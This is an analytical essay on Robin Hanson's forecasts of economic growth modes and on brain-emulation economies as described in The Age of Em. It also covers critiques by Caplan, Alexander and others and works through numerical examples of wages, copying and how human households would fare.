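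Hanson also refitted both formulas using only the data up to 1900. The plain sum then predicts 35-fold growth in output over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in DeLong's figures. The flexible formula predicts only 22-fold growth, because it places the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060. Industry was well established by 1900, so this is a fair test of whether the formulas can track an acceleration that has already begun, but not of whether they can predict a new one.

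The date of the next growth mode is harder to estimate than its speed. Under the preferred fit, the industrial era would have ended in 1976 or 1996 if it had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did. A comparison with the 16 doublings of brain size gives 2072, and another way of counting doublings gives dates between 2067 and 2120. The change would be abrupt whenever it came. In Hanson's illustration, growth first picks up noticeably in 2041, and by 2047 output has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

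In 2008, he restated the forecast for IEEE Spectrum. Growth had become about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry, so a similar jump would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month. That range doesn't quite match the starting figure, since 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 is three months. A range of a week to a month follows only if the calculation starts from the preferred fit's doubling time of 6.3 years, but with that figure the jump to industry was 140-fold rather than 60-fold.

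### The worst investment anyone makes

The same month he announced the growth modes, Hanson published *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, arguing that no single technology was likely to set off very fast growth. The paper starts from the market for investment, where investors fund the best projects first and the interest rate settles at the return on the worst project still funded.

An invention that makes a few good projects much better does surprisingly little to speed up economic growth. Hanson's example is the market for PC operating systems. Microsoft's position eventually gave it many very profitable opportunities, but any company could have competed for that position, and competitors tried harder because they expected such profits. Their efforts used up most of the extra return. Hanson concluded that for the whole economy to grow much faster, technology has to raise the return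 on the worst investment anyone makes, so it has to improve almost every kind of capital.

His equations show how demanding this is:

growth of total output = (p − n) × x ÷ (1 − x)

Here p is how heavily people discount the future, about 3 percent a year, and n is population growth, which was then 1.4 percent. The share x is the fraction of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the fraction of the gains that investors keep. Hanson labels the result as growth per person, but his other equations imply that it is total growth. He worked back from growth rates to put x at 68 percent in 1995.

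| x | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 3.4% | 20 years |
| 90% | 14% | 5 years |
| 99% | 158% | 5 months |
| 99.9% | 1,600% | 2 weeks |

By Hanson's estimates, x had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 34 percent in 1825 and 50 percent in 1905. If the trend continued, x would approach 100 percent around 2150. So even the skeptical paper allowed for explosive growth, but from all new technologies accumulating over a century and a half. Hanson wrote that anyone who expected it sooner should explain in standard economic terms why a particular technology would meet the conditions.

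Machine workers largely meet the condition of breadth, because nearly all production uses labor. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson contrasts them with advanced nanotechnology, which he thinks would only cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, a sector that makes up less than 10 percent of the American economy. Most income in rich countries is wages, and he argues that much of the rest pays for labor indirectly.

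The improvement would be gradual. Investors would start building machine workers as soon as the machines were even slightly profitable, so the first ones would hardly raise returns. Returns would climb only as the machines got cheaper.

Speed is the greater difficulty, because Hanson's skeptical paper includes regulatory approval and slow physical processes among the possible bottlenecks. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, the interest rate would be about 1,600 percent a year, so a power station would have to earn back its price in roughly three weeks. If it took a year to build, the economy would be millions of times larger by the time it opened. Everything important to production would have to be quick to make. The formal model assumes instant construction and still gives a doubling time of 18 months, about forty times as long as the historical forecast.

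### Few jumps and poor data

The human economy's growth has suddenly accelerated twice. Hanson's third case compares growth in brains with growth in economic output, which he concedes are not directly comparable.

The growth rate of the hunting era, and so the size of the jump to farming, depends on a few population estimates. One is a genetic estimate of about ten thousand people two million years ago. Roodman points out that this covers only the breeding population from which living people descend, not everyone alive at the time. Another, from a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss, is half a million people at some time between one million and 500,000 BC. Roodman multiplied the area and population density given in that paper and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error. With the corrected number, the population would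 have fallen by more than half before farming began, and there would be no steady hunting growth mode.

The older population guesses that Hanson discarded start with 125,000 people a million years ago and imply a doubling time of about 200,000 years, close to his. The jump is therefore about the same size with either source, but both sources are largely guesswork.

Later figures are not much more reliable. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel traced the usual population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. DeLong's method of inferring income also agrees poorly with estimates that Angus Maddison later published. Maddison found that income per head fell slightly between the years 1 and 1000 and then rose by a quarter by 1500, whereas DeLong's method gives a large rise followed by a small one. When DeLong republished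 his estimates in Equitable Growth's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present [1998]* (2014), he wrote that it was time to update them.

There is better evidence that farming sped up growth, at least in Europe. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, compared the proportion of young skeletons in prehistoric cemeteries with the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period. Both indicate that the population grew faster after farming arrived. They do not show that growth was steady before or afterwards, as it would have to be for either period to count as a growth mode.

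In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that his model predicts a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed 5,000 years ago, with no separate leap in human behavior 50,000 years ago. As support, he cites archaeological finds suggesting that modern behavior developed gradually. But his fitted curve does not predict this smooth acceleration. With the published values, growth does not reach even twice the hunting rate until about 8000 BC, so the finds provide little evidence about whether the fit is right.

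### What would cause a jump

Hanson suggests that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density, and that the new economy then grows inside the old one until it dominates. For example, the number of scientific journals was already doubling every 15 years in the eighteenth century, when world output took about a century to double.

The fitted equations contain no such threshold. Every mode is present from the beginning and only needs time to grow, so, as Roodman remarks, the seeds of industry already existed two million years ago. This is hard to take literally. Industry became the largest term in the plain sum in 1903, and if we halve it for every 15 years before then, it amounts to less than one person's output at any date before roughly 1400.

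J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, found the forecast of a week to a month "a bit hard to swallow". In Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2*, he argues that feedback loops, such as machines that make machines, produce growth modes, and that the speed of the loop should determine the speed of growth. He also objects that jumps of constant size lead to infinity. If each mode lasts for about ten doublings and is a hundred times faster than the last, an economy doubling every two weeks would give way within months to one doubling every few hours. Finney had noticed this in 1999. Hanson answers in the paper that physical limits would probably stop the sequence within a few decades.

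Hall proposes instead that the jumps shrink. If they fall by a factor of four each time, from 250 to 60 to 15, the next doubling time is one year, which he notes is close to the pace of improvement in computers. Two data points are too few to distinguish a constant factor from a shrinking one, and Hall calls part of his own reasoning "a shot in the dark". Still, his estimate and Hanson's formal model both tie growth to how fast computers improve, and both give a doubling time of a year or two, while only the extrapolation from earlier jumps gives weeks.

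### One long acceleration

Some economists see no separate growth modes in the historical record. In Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the growth rate of population rises in proportion to population, because more people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and better technology feeds more people.

Growth of this kind is *hyperbolic*. If a population takes 900 years to double, the next doubling takes 450 years and the one after that 225. The infinite series of doublings takes 1,800 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues calculated from past population data that this would happen on Friday, 13 November 2026. Births had begun to slow long before that date.

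When Hanson fitted a hyperbola to his data, its average error was 10 percent and it reached infinity in 2004. This comparison favors the growth modes more than it should, because each of his formulas has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has two or three. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel, raised this objection and added that people take the three-mode story seriously mainly because they already think of farming and industry as revolutions.

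Other researchers report close hyperbolic fits. The curves in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) account for 99.6 percent of the variation in world output between the years 1 and 1973. According to *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017), growth followed a hyperbola until about 1955 and then fell below it, with no takeoff at the Industrial Revolution. Such high percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because a few very large recent values dominate the calculation. A curve can fit the early centuries badly and still account for nearly all the variation.

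Roodman's 2020 paper is the most careful version of this reading. He lets random shocks affect later growth, so that an early epidemic could delay everything after it, and estimates how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. With his preferred data, from 10,000 BC onward, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent. Most historical observations fall near the middle of the range the model predicts for them. In the model's projections, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047, and the chance that it never does is about one in 10^69.

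Roodman takes the predicted infinity as a sign that the model leaves something out, and shows that the same equations can produce a collapse if production uses up natural resources. The model also underpredicts growth in the nineteenth century, as the growth-modes reading would suggest, and overpredicts growth since 1960, and these are the two periods that matter most here. Hanson's preferred fit overpredicts recent growth too, because it predicts that growth in the industrial mode is still accelerating.

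Garfinkel doubts that the existing data can settle the matter. When he fitted Kremer's equation to population figures up to 1700, he could not rule out growth at a constant rate. He leans toward a one-time change around the Industrial Revolution, partly because farming societies differed from industrial ones in so many ways, including their energy sources and schools. Even so, he thinks two past accelerations make a third reasonably likely.

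The choice between the readings matters less than it seems for whether growth could speed up again. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that both point to a dramatic acceleration this century, while granting that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern. The readings differ more on causes. In Kremer's account, extra output leads to extra people, and that link broke when richer families began having fewer children. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that machines able to replace human labor might change this. An economy could then turn output into workers again, and the workers into ideas. Its growth rate would depend on how quickly factories could build the machines, which cannot be estimated from the history of farming and industry.

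## The Age of Em: a detailed emulation economy

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson looks at factories to estimate how quickly they could build machine workers. The estimate is a small part of the book, which also covers wages, working hours, marriage, swearing, cities and law.

Hanson assumes that emulations have become cheap, then asks what the standard results in each academic field imply, one field at a time. He said in a talk about the book that when a question gets complicated, he moves on to the next. He describes the economy after it has settled down, because people are easier to predict once they are used to their circumstances. Markets are competitive and lightly regulated. An owner can switch an emulation on or off, copy it, erase it, or run it faster or slower. But nobody understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of small changes, which Hanson calls tweaks.

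A forecast this detailed is bound to be wrong somewhere. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson says that he almost never combines several speculative details to reach a further conclusion, so readers can reject some and keep the rest. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016) quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if its key assumptions hold. Those assumptions matter more than any detail, since most of the book depends on low wages and on minds that nobody can redesign.

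### Pay and running costs

The wage forecast extends the copying argument of 1994. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to at most roughly four times the cost of hardware and utilities once firms have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful tweaks. Pairing each scan with any one of the tweaks would give employers up to a million kinds of worker, so they could usually replace an expensive worker with another nearly as good. If an emulation costs $8,000 a year to run, its wage could be up to about $32,000. The copied contract lawyers in the earlier example earn $10,000, well within that range.

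The formal growth model left out power and cooling. In the book, emulations spend about as much on these as on renting hardware. In Hanson's chapter *Variations* (2016), the energy needed for each computing operation falls along with hardware costs, so pay keeps falling throughout the era.

An emulation's running cost is proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed, because a faster emulation uses more processors in parallel. An hour of experienced time therefore costs the same at any speed. If hardware costs $1 per experienced hour and a legal brief takes 1,000 hours, the brief costs $1,000 whether the emulated lawyer works at human speed for six weeks or runs 1,000 times faster and finishes in an hour. For this reason, Hanson does not expect speed itself to add much to economic growth.

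Running an emulation faster helps with work that is hard to divide. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a firm of 341 people with one boss for every four subordinates. Its top three levels contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. One manager running 21 times faster could do all their jobs and would have fewer meetings to attend.

Hanson expects a typical emulation to run at about 1,000 times human speed. At that speed, emulations more than about 15 kilometers apart notice a delay in conversation, which discourages running much faster. A month feels like 83 years to them, so an economy that doubles every month would seem to them to change more slowly than today's economy does to us.

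An emulation can retire cheaply by running more slowly. In Alexander's example, an emulation costs $100 a year to run at full speed and has saved $10. At a thousandth of that speed, it costs 10 cents a year, which 1 percent interest on its savings would cover indefinitely. It would experience about nine hours of life each year.

### Copies that last a day

An emulated brain still gets tired. Its employer pays for three hours of computing per hour of work if it works 8 hours in every 24, or two if it works 12, which Hanson thinks more likely. Employers can avoid most of this cost by copying a rested worker in the morning and ending or retiring the copy when it has finished the day's work. Hanson calls such copies "spurs", estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three, and expects them to do most of the work.

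Robin Hanson gives the example of an emulated plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. That copy remembers a life of leisure, although work takes up about 99 percent of the time that the plumber and his copies experience.

The drawback is that whatever the other copies learn is lost. Hanson acknowledges that workers in many jobs become more useful as they get to know their customers, tools and suppliers, which favors workers who last longer.

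### Training one worker and copying it

Suppose a firm needs 10,000 workers for five years. Training one costs $200,000, and running one costs $8,000 a year, or $40,000 over the five years. The table compares three ways to staff the firm, with invented numbers.

| Method | Training cost per worker | Training and running cost per worker | Output per worker | Cost per 100 units of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
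| Train all 10,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 | 100 | $240,000 |
| Train one and copy it | $20 | $40,020 | 100 | $40,020 |
| Train 100 and copy the best | $2,000 | $42,000 | 130 | $32,300 |

Copying lowers the cost of the work by five-sixths. Training another 99 candidates costs nearly $20 million, but it pays off because every copy has the skill of the best candidate. Hanson expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary little, because a bad trainee wastes one training fee while a brilliant one improves the whole workforce. A firm that needs only one worker of a certain kind saves nothing by copying.

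For the same reason, work would be concentrated in a few families of copies, which Hanson calls clans. He expects the 1,000 most productive clans, each descended from one human, to earn most wages. Many industries already have only a few big suppliers, and he thinks labor would too. His figure is rough; in 2012 he guessed about 300 clans. Individual members would still earn little. A clan of a billion copies earning $10,000 each would take in $10 trillion a year, but it would have to pay for a billion computers.

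### Labor's share of income

Hanson also predicts that wages will make up a larger share of world income. In *Variations*, the price of computing falls faster than the price of other equipment, so employers replace equipment with emulated workers. But each worker also earns less, and in a Cobb-Douglas economy the two effects cancel. Labor's share rises only if the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment is above one, and the estimates in Trammell and Korinek's survey suggest that it is below one.

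Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would lower labor's share. Much of their disagreement with Hanson is about how to classify an emulation. They count machines as capital, whereas he counts an emulation's pay as wages. If an emulation earns $10,000 and spends $8,000 on hardware, power, cooling and space, most of its wage goes to the owners of computers and power stations.

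### How fast factories could copy themselves

Once factories can make workers as well as equipment, growth depends mainly on how long equipment takes to produce an equal amount of new equipment. Hanson estimates this time from existing machines. In a passage that Bryan Caplan quotes in an Econlib review, Hanson describes 3D printers that can print half of their own parts in about three days. If the other half took just as long, a printer could copy itself in a week, or in five weeks if the other half took ten times longer. In another passage, which Alexander quotes, Hanson writes that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equivalent to their own. Past jumps between growth modes suggest a week to a month. He settles on one month as a working figure.

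These machines copy only part of what they depend on, since other firms supply their metal, electricity and buildings. A factory might reproduce its machines in two months, but if machines are only a third of the capital that has to double, and the rest is equally hard to make, doubling everything takes six months, even if nobody consumes anything in the meantime. Hanson also mentions designs, by then two to three decades old, for systems that might copy themselves almost completely in 6 to 12 months. These designs are a better guide to a whole economy than a printer is, and they suggest it would double 15 to 30 times faster than today's, rather than 180 times.

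In *Brain Emulation Economies* (Angle Journal, 2015), Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few huge cities. Today, doubling a city's population raises productivity by about 10 percent per person but increases the cost of traffic congestion by 34 percent. Emulations could avoid most of that congestion by meeting in virtual reality. Their buildings would be put up quickly and wear out early. If interest rates match growth and the economy doubles monthly, a dollar of income a year from now would be worth about a fortieth of a cent today, so there would be little reason to build anything to last.

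### Which conclusions need emulations

In his 2012 talk, Hanson separated the conclusions that depend on emulations from those that hold for any robot that factories can make and copy. The table applies the same division to the book's main economic claims.

| Conclusion | Kind of worker it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap training | Any copyable worker | A copy keeps the skills of the original |
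| Pay close to running cost | Any copyable worker that can do nearly all jobs | Employers make more workers while pay exceeds cost |
| Much faster growth | Any copyable worker that can do nearly all jobs | People are no longer the scarce input |
| Savings from copies that last a day | Emulations | Other machines may not need rest |
| A thousand families descended from humans | Emulations | Other machines have no human original |
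| Human friendships, politics and religion | Emulations | The workers remember being people |

Emulation makes it easier to believe that machines could do nearly every job. In the interview *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (Klein, 2016), Hanson argues that emulations are so similar to people that if they are much better than people at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them.

### Caplan on bottlenecks

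Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, accepted the technology for the sake of argument but still called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He cited zoning, other regulation, natural resources and location as limits on growth, and argued that if emulations were bad at any crucial task, everyone would have to wait for humans to do it. He said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the world's growth rate, which would mean the economy doubled about every seven and a half years.

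In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) replied that people could have made the same argument against the jumps to farming and industry. In his view, such obstacles delay the start of a new era but eventually give way, especially when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. In a rejoinder on Econlib (2016), Caplan wrote that faster change meets more obstacles. He put the chance that emulations would lead the economy to double monthly at one in a million at most, and predicted that at least 95 percent of empirical growth economists would agree with him. In an earlier summary on Econlib, he had written that even a yearly doubling would never happen. In the comments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked which bottleneck no amount of technology could double in a year.

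Caplan does not estimate how much any of his obstacles would slow growth, and his one-in-a-million estimate comes from a general rule that fantastic claims are almost always false. But Hanson's historical reply is also weak, because the transition to industry led to an economy that doubles every fifteen years, which is little help in judging whether builders could finish a power station in a week. In 2012 he had conceded that growth would be slower if emulations could not adapt to such rapid change. His wage forecast could still hold with slower growth. Even in an economy that doubled every five years, pay would fall toward the cost of hardware if factories could make workers faster than demand for them grew.

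### Docile or frightened workers

Caplan also expected employers to copy humble workaholics with little personal life, and so thought most of what Hanson infers from ordinary human behavior would be wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged about 80 percent of the claims on them to be wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) counted 12 disputed claims out of 19 and attributed six of the 12 to Caplan's belief that emulations would be like robots.

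Hanson replied that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan for research showing otherwise. He also noted that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and that we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves. If Caplan is right, the book's account of friendship and politics is weakened most. The wage forecast becomes more secure, because docile workers with few wants will accept low pay.

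A more troubling question was why owners would not use pain to motivate emulations. Hanson answered that, according to research on motivation, threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical work. Caplan objected that this research covers workers who can quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. He added that punishment usually backfires when owners do not know how much a worker can do, because they punish workers for missing impossible targets, but that owners of emulations would know what to demand because they would have many copies of the same few people.

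One weapons program is weak evidence about ordinary jobs, but Caplan is right that studies of free workers cannot settle the question. The history is also disputed, and Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, wrote that some statements in the survey of slavery Robin Hanson published during the debate were wrong. Hanson also argues in his defense that low wages leave slave owners little to gain. This argument accounts for the pay an owner saves, but not for any extra work that fear might produce.

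### Would the workers stay human?

Alexander largely accepts the economic analysis but doubts that the workers would remain recognizably human. Hanson suggests tweaks that suppress sexual desire. Alexander expects employers to go further, with stimulants that act on selected parts of the brain and switches that control a worker's feelings of reward. Researchers could test each change on thousands of identical copies and use backups to restore any that went wrong.

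In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) replied that human habits exist because they were useful, and that competition would adapt most of them rather than remove them. Breaks raise output even among motivated workers. A wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and people who neglect their colleagues often lose out to those who don't. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson cites research in which mental performance falls by 0.1 percent per minute of work and recovers by 1 percent per minute of rest, and concludes that about a tenth of the workday should be breaks.

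A reader replied that if a tweak let an emulation do the same work with 10 percent less processing, its copies could take over a whole industry, and the tweak's inventor could charge for it. This argument is hard to dismiss because Hanson uses the same logic to predict that a thousand families will take most of the work. His wage forecast also assumes a thousand useful tweaks. The workers stay human-like only if such tweaks make small differences, and economics cannot establish that because it is a claim about brains.

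### Whom the economy would serve

Alexander also asks what all this production would be for. He imagines a battery company that replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with machines because each change raises profits. Eventually its shareholders are automated funds, and its customers are companies that haul raw materials for other companies. If every firm did this, the economy could keep growing without benefiting anyone, and he thinks an emulation economy would already be partway to that outcome.

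Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Caplan's review, asked what the emulations would produce and why. Hanson answered that they would mostly produce what they need to exist, such as computers, energy, cooling and buildings. Most of the economy's output would therefore go to the emulations themselves, so the economy's value depends largely on whether their lives are worth living.

Alexander (2016) later softened his argument in *Ascended Economy?*. Companies start out selling to people, or to other companies that do, and people ultimately own them. A steel company and a mining-robot company that traded only with each other could grow forever without serving anyone, but he thought such a loop would probably arise only by accident.

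Hanson replied to the original review that a life centered on work can be good. He pointed out that Alexander had a demanding full-time job and also wrote long essays, and that many of the people we most admire are workaholics. This is a reasonable defense of emulations who enjoy their work as Alexander does. It is much less convincing for workers whose employers control their feelings of reward, because those workers would feel content however they were treated.

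## What humans live on when wages collapse

The machine workers in Hanson's models can live on wages that would not keep a human alive. Hanson still expects humans as a group to become very rich, because they would also receive income as owners.

In the 2001 model, output eventually grows by 45 percent a year and the human population by 1.5 percent. Hanson concludes that consumption per human can rise rapidly "if humans own a fixed fraction of capital". Capital here includes machine workers and loans to them.

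| | Change per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Human wage | −35% | 1/32 of the starting level |
| Income per machine worker | −35% | 1/32 of the starting level |
| Income per human, with a constant share of capital | +43.5% | 77 times the starting level |

After a conversation with Hanson in 2011, Caplan summed up the forecast on Econlib as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Simon is the economist Julian Simon, who thought growing populations make people richer.

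Even if the human share of capital halved every two years, average income per human would still rise by about 9 percent a year. Hanson expected the share of people who avoided copying to shrink. The more serious problem is that average income can rise quickly while many people own nothing.

### A household with savings

Suppose a household earns $50,000 a year in wages and has $100,000 in assets. Its wages would halve every two years. If it spent 3 percent of its assets each year, what remained would still grow by 45 percent a year. This illustration is not a forecast, because it applies the model's long-run rates from the first day and ignores the transition.

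| Year | Wages | Spending from assets | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $3,000 | $53,000 |
| 2 | $25,000 | $7,400 | $32,400 |
| 3 | $17,700 | $11,600 | $29,300 |
| 4 | $12,500 | $18,100 | $30,600 |
| 6 | $6,300 | $44,600 | $50,900 |
| 10 | $1,600 | $270,000 | $272,000 |

Spending falls to a low of about $29,000 a little after year three and passes $50,000 again after about six years. A household without assets has only its wages, which are below $2,000 after ten years. If a household had $10,000 in assets, its spending would fall below $11,000 in year six and not return to $50,000 until year eleven.

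The household could avoid the dip by spending more of its assets early. The assets earn 48 percent a year before withdrawals, so about $44,000 would keep total spending at $50,000 indefinitely. If assets earned 10 percent and wages fell as fast as before, the household would need about $390,000. So people with modest savings are safe only if growth is as fast as Hanson predicts.

Humans also need to own the right assets when the transition begins. A bond that pays $6,000 a year forever is worth $100,000 when the interest rate is 6 percent, but about $13,000 when it is 46 percent. If a household held its savings in such bonds, they would lose most of their market value, and the household would still receive $6,000 a year while the economy grew.

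### Jobs reserved for people

People without assets could still earn a living if customers insisted on being served by humans, which Hanson suggests might be a mark of status. If customers always spent 5 percent of the economy's output on human service, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, but wages would eventually rise as fast as output per human. Wages made up 25 percent of output before the transition, so a worker who had earned $50,000 would earn $10,000 at first and about $190,000 after ten years.

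Human service would be hard to sustain at a constant 5 percent of output, because output includes everything that machine workers spend on their own upkeep. If humans received a tenth of the world's income and were the only customers for human service, they would have to spend half of that income on one another's services.

*Superintelligence 17*, part of an online reading guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, quotes a more optimistic view from the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen expects people who work well with machines to become extremely wealthy and to pay others well to be their "personal servants". His example is a doctor, whose work seemed to him to be largely befriending, persuading and motivating patients. An emulated doctor could do those things too, so the job is safe from emulations only if patients care that their doctor is biological.

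### People who start with little

Trammell reports in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Forty-two percent held no stocks as of 2022. Wealth in the United States has a Gini coefficient of 0.75, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. The coefficient for income before redistribution is 0.42. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

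The kinds of assets poorer people own put them at a further disadvantage. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, mostly their own homes. Trammell expects cheap houses to gain little value from automation, because they contribute nothing to making computers, robots or energy. Stocks should do better, but their ownership is far more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9.

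Large investors also tend to earn higher returns. Suppose a household's assets grow at 40 percent a year, compounded continuously, in an economy that grows at 45 percent. After ten years, its share of the world's wealth has fallen by about 40 percent, but its assets have grown 55-fold. Unequal returns therefore increase inequality without making savers poor. Only people who start with almost nothing, or who spend what they have, are left without an income.

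Poor countries have been catching up with rich ones because they have many workers who become more productive with better equipment. Trammell argues that this catch-up would end once capital can do the workers' jobs, leaving incomes per person roughly proportional to the capital each country started with.

### Rent

Assets also have to keep up with rents. In Hanson's model, owners of land and other fixed factors receive a constant share of output, so average rents rise as fast as output. The household in the table spends $272,000 in year ten, but by then rents have risen 90-fold. Even if it spent all of that on rent, it could rent only as much land as $3,000 would have rented at the start.

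A commenter on Caplan's 2011 post objected that people who own enough land to feed and house themselves would be fine, while everyone else would face exorbitant rents. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson accepts that astronomical rents would exclude most humans from the densest areas, but argues that even a small part of the new wealth would let people live comfortably somewhere.

In the interview with Klein, Hanson says that emulations crowd into a few cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while". As long as that lasts, rents elsewhere can stay low, though most homeowners will gain little. If power plants and factories later spread across the countryside, landowners will gain and tenants will suffer. Trammell points out that the price of a median American house currently buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the value of a small-town house is not in the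 land, so someone who owns only such a house is poorly protected against rising land prices.

### Selling wages before they fall

In 1994, Hanson advised people to diversify while their labor was still valuable, by buying mutual funds and real estate or by exchanging a fraction of their future wages for other assets. He said anyone who could not diversify should save more. He warned that tax laws encouraged people to put too much of their wealth into real estate, and that people who failed to diversify might later demand that politicians fix their mistake.

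Such a sale has to happen before investors expect wages to fall. Suppose a worker expects to earn $50,000 a year for thirty more years, and investors discount future income at 6 percent a year. A tenth of those wages is worth about $70,000 to investors who expect pay to stay level, but only about $12,000 to investors who expect it to halve every two years. With the returns in the household example, $70,000 would be more than enough to replace the lost wages.

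Hanson's *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* turns this advice into a tradable contract that pays out if automation suddenly takes most jobs. He suggests defining this as a fall in labor force participation from above 35 percent to below 10 percent in less than ten years, before an agreed date. A seller splits a share in a global index fund into two parts, one for a worker and one for an investor. The worker's part becomes the whole share if the event happens, and otherwise the investor's part does.

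If the share costs $100 and traders think the event has a 5 percent chance, the worker might pay $5 and the investor $95. The seller takes no risk, because the two parts together are always worth exactly one share. The public could also use the prices as a warning that traders had begun to think the event more likely.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 percent yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. At those odds, $300 buys a payout of $30,000, or one year's pay. If assets earned 48 percent afterwards, replacing the wage permanently would take a payout of about $63,000, at a premium of $625 a year. If they earned 5 percent, it would take $600,000, at a premium of $6,000 a year. The definition of the insured event also excludes gradual change, so workers who lost their jobs over fifteen years might get nothing.

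Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment harmed society. Hanson replied that the more people had insurance, the less harm there would be. He also warned against relying on local taxes, since a region's economy might collapse along with its jobs.

### Would the workers respect human property?

Savings and insurance help only if people get to keep them. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares humans to retirees. Today's workers don't kill retirees and take their property, partly because doing so would threaten legal and financial institutions that everyone relies on, and partly because they have social ties to retirees. When he put the comparison to about 70 retired people, many thought only empathy protected them. In *Retiring Humans*, he writes that many people find it hard to appreciate the economic reasons for respecting property.

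The 1994 essay makes a similar argument about short people, who could kill all the tall people but would then have to worry about which group was next. Hanson acknowledged that violence is more common between groups that live apart or have different cultures. He therefore recommended integrating emulations into human society, and warned against banishing them to space, treating them as property or taxing them especially heavily.

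Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) to calling humans "marginalized" if they owned most of the wealth, since nobody would describe foragers that way if they owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets. He also doubted that humans could keep such wealth. Emulations would experience millennia in one human year, so even a 0.5 percent chance of expropriation in each of their generations would compound to about 40 percent per human year.

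That figure requires about 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson treats as typical, a year contains only about 33 thirty-year generations, and the annual risk is about 15 percent. Over the six years that the household in the table needs to recover, the risk would still exceed 60 percent. The calculation assumes that every generation faces the same risk, however long peace has lasted. Hanson could reply that institutions become harder to overturn as more people come to depend on them.

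Caplan, by contrast, argued on Econlib that emulations would develop a separate identity within a few of their own generations, while humans would contribute nothing to the economy. Hanson's later scenario supports this worry because it puts emulations in their own dense cities, far from most humans and living at a different speed, which is the kind of separation Hanson had warned against in 1994. Caplan thought humans would be safe only if emulations were docile, which he considered likely.

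Humans might also lose their position without violence. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned nearly all capital and controlled politics before the Industrial Revolution, then lost its dominance. An aristocrat who sold land to buy shares in factories could have kept up financially. But money alone might not preserve political power, and Hanson's financial advice does not address that risk.

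### Whom to tax and whom to pay

Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them, because emulation would increase total wealth and a tax could share the gains with people who would otherwise lose out. He added in a footnote that, if each copy is counted separately, this would be "a tax on the poor, paid to the relatively rich".

Suppose such a tax took $1,000 a year from each copied contract lawyer. Their pay would rise to $11,000, and copying would stop at about 83,000 lawyers instead of 100,000. The higher pay covers the tax, so the remaining copies are no worse off, but clients pay more and about 17,000 copies never exist. The tax raises nearly $83 million, enough to pay each of the 1,000 displaced human lawyers about $83,000 a year. Because there are so many copies, even a small tax per copy could replace most of the human lawyers' lost income.

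James Hughes, Hanson's opponent in the 2006 debate, favored a guaranteed basic income rather than leaving people to rely on owning stocks. He also wanted strong regulation to slow the transition. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), he wrote that most people would have little confidence of being better off once their labor lost its value. He owned mutual funds himself, but felt that unaccountable elites controlled the political institutions that would decide his future.

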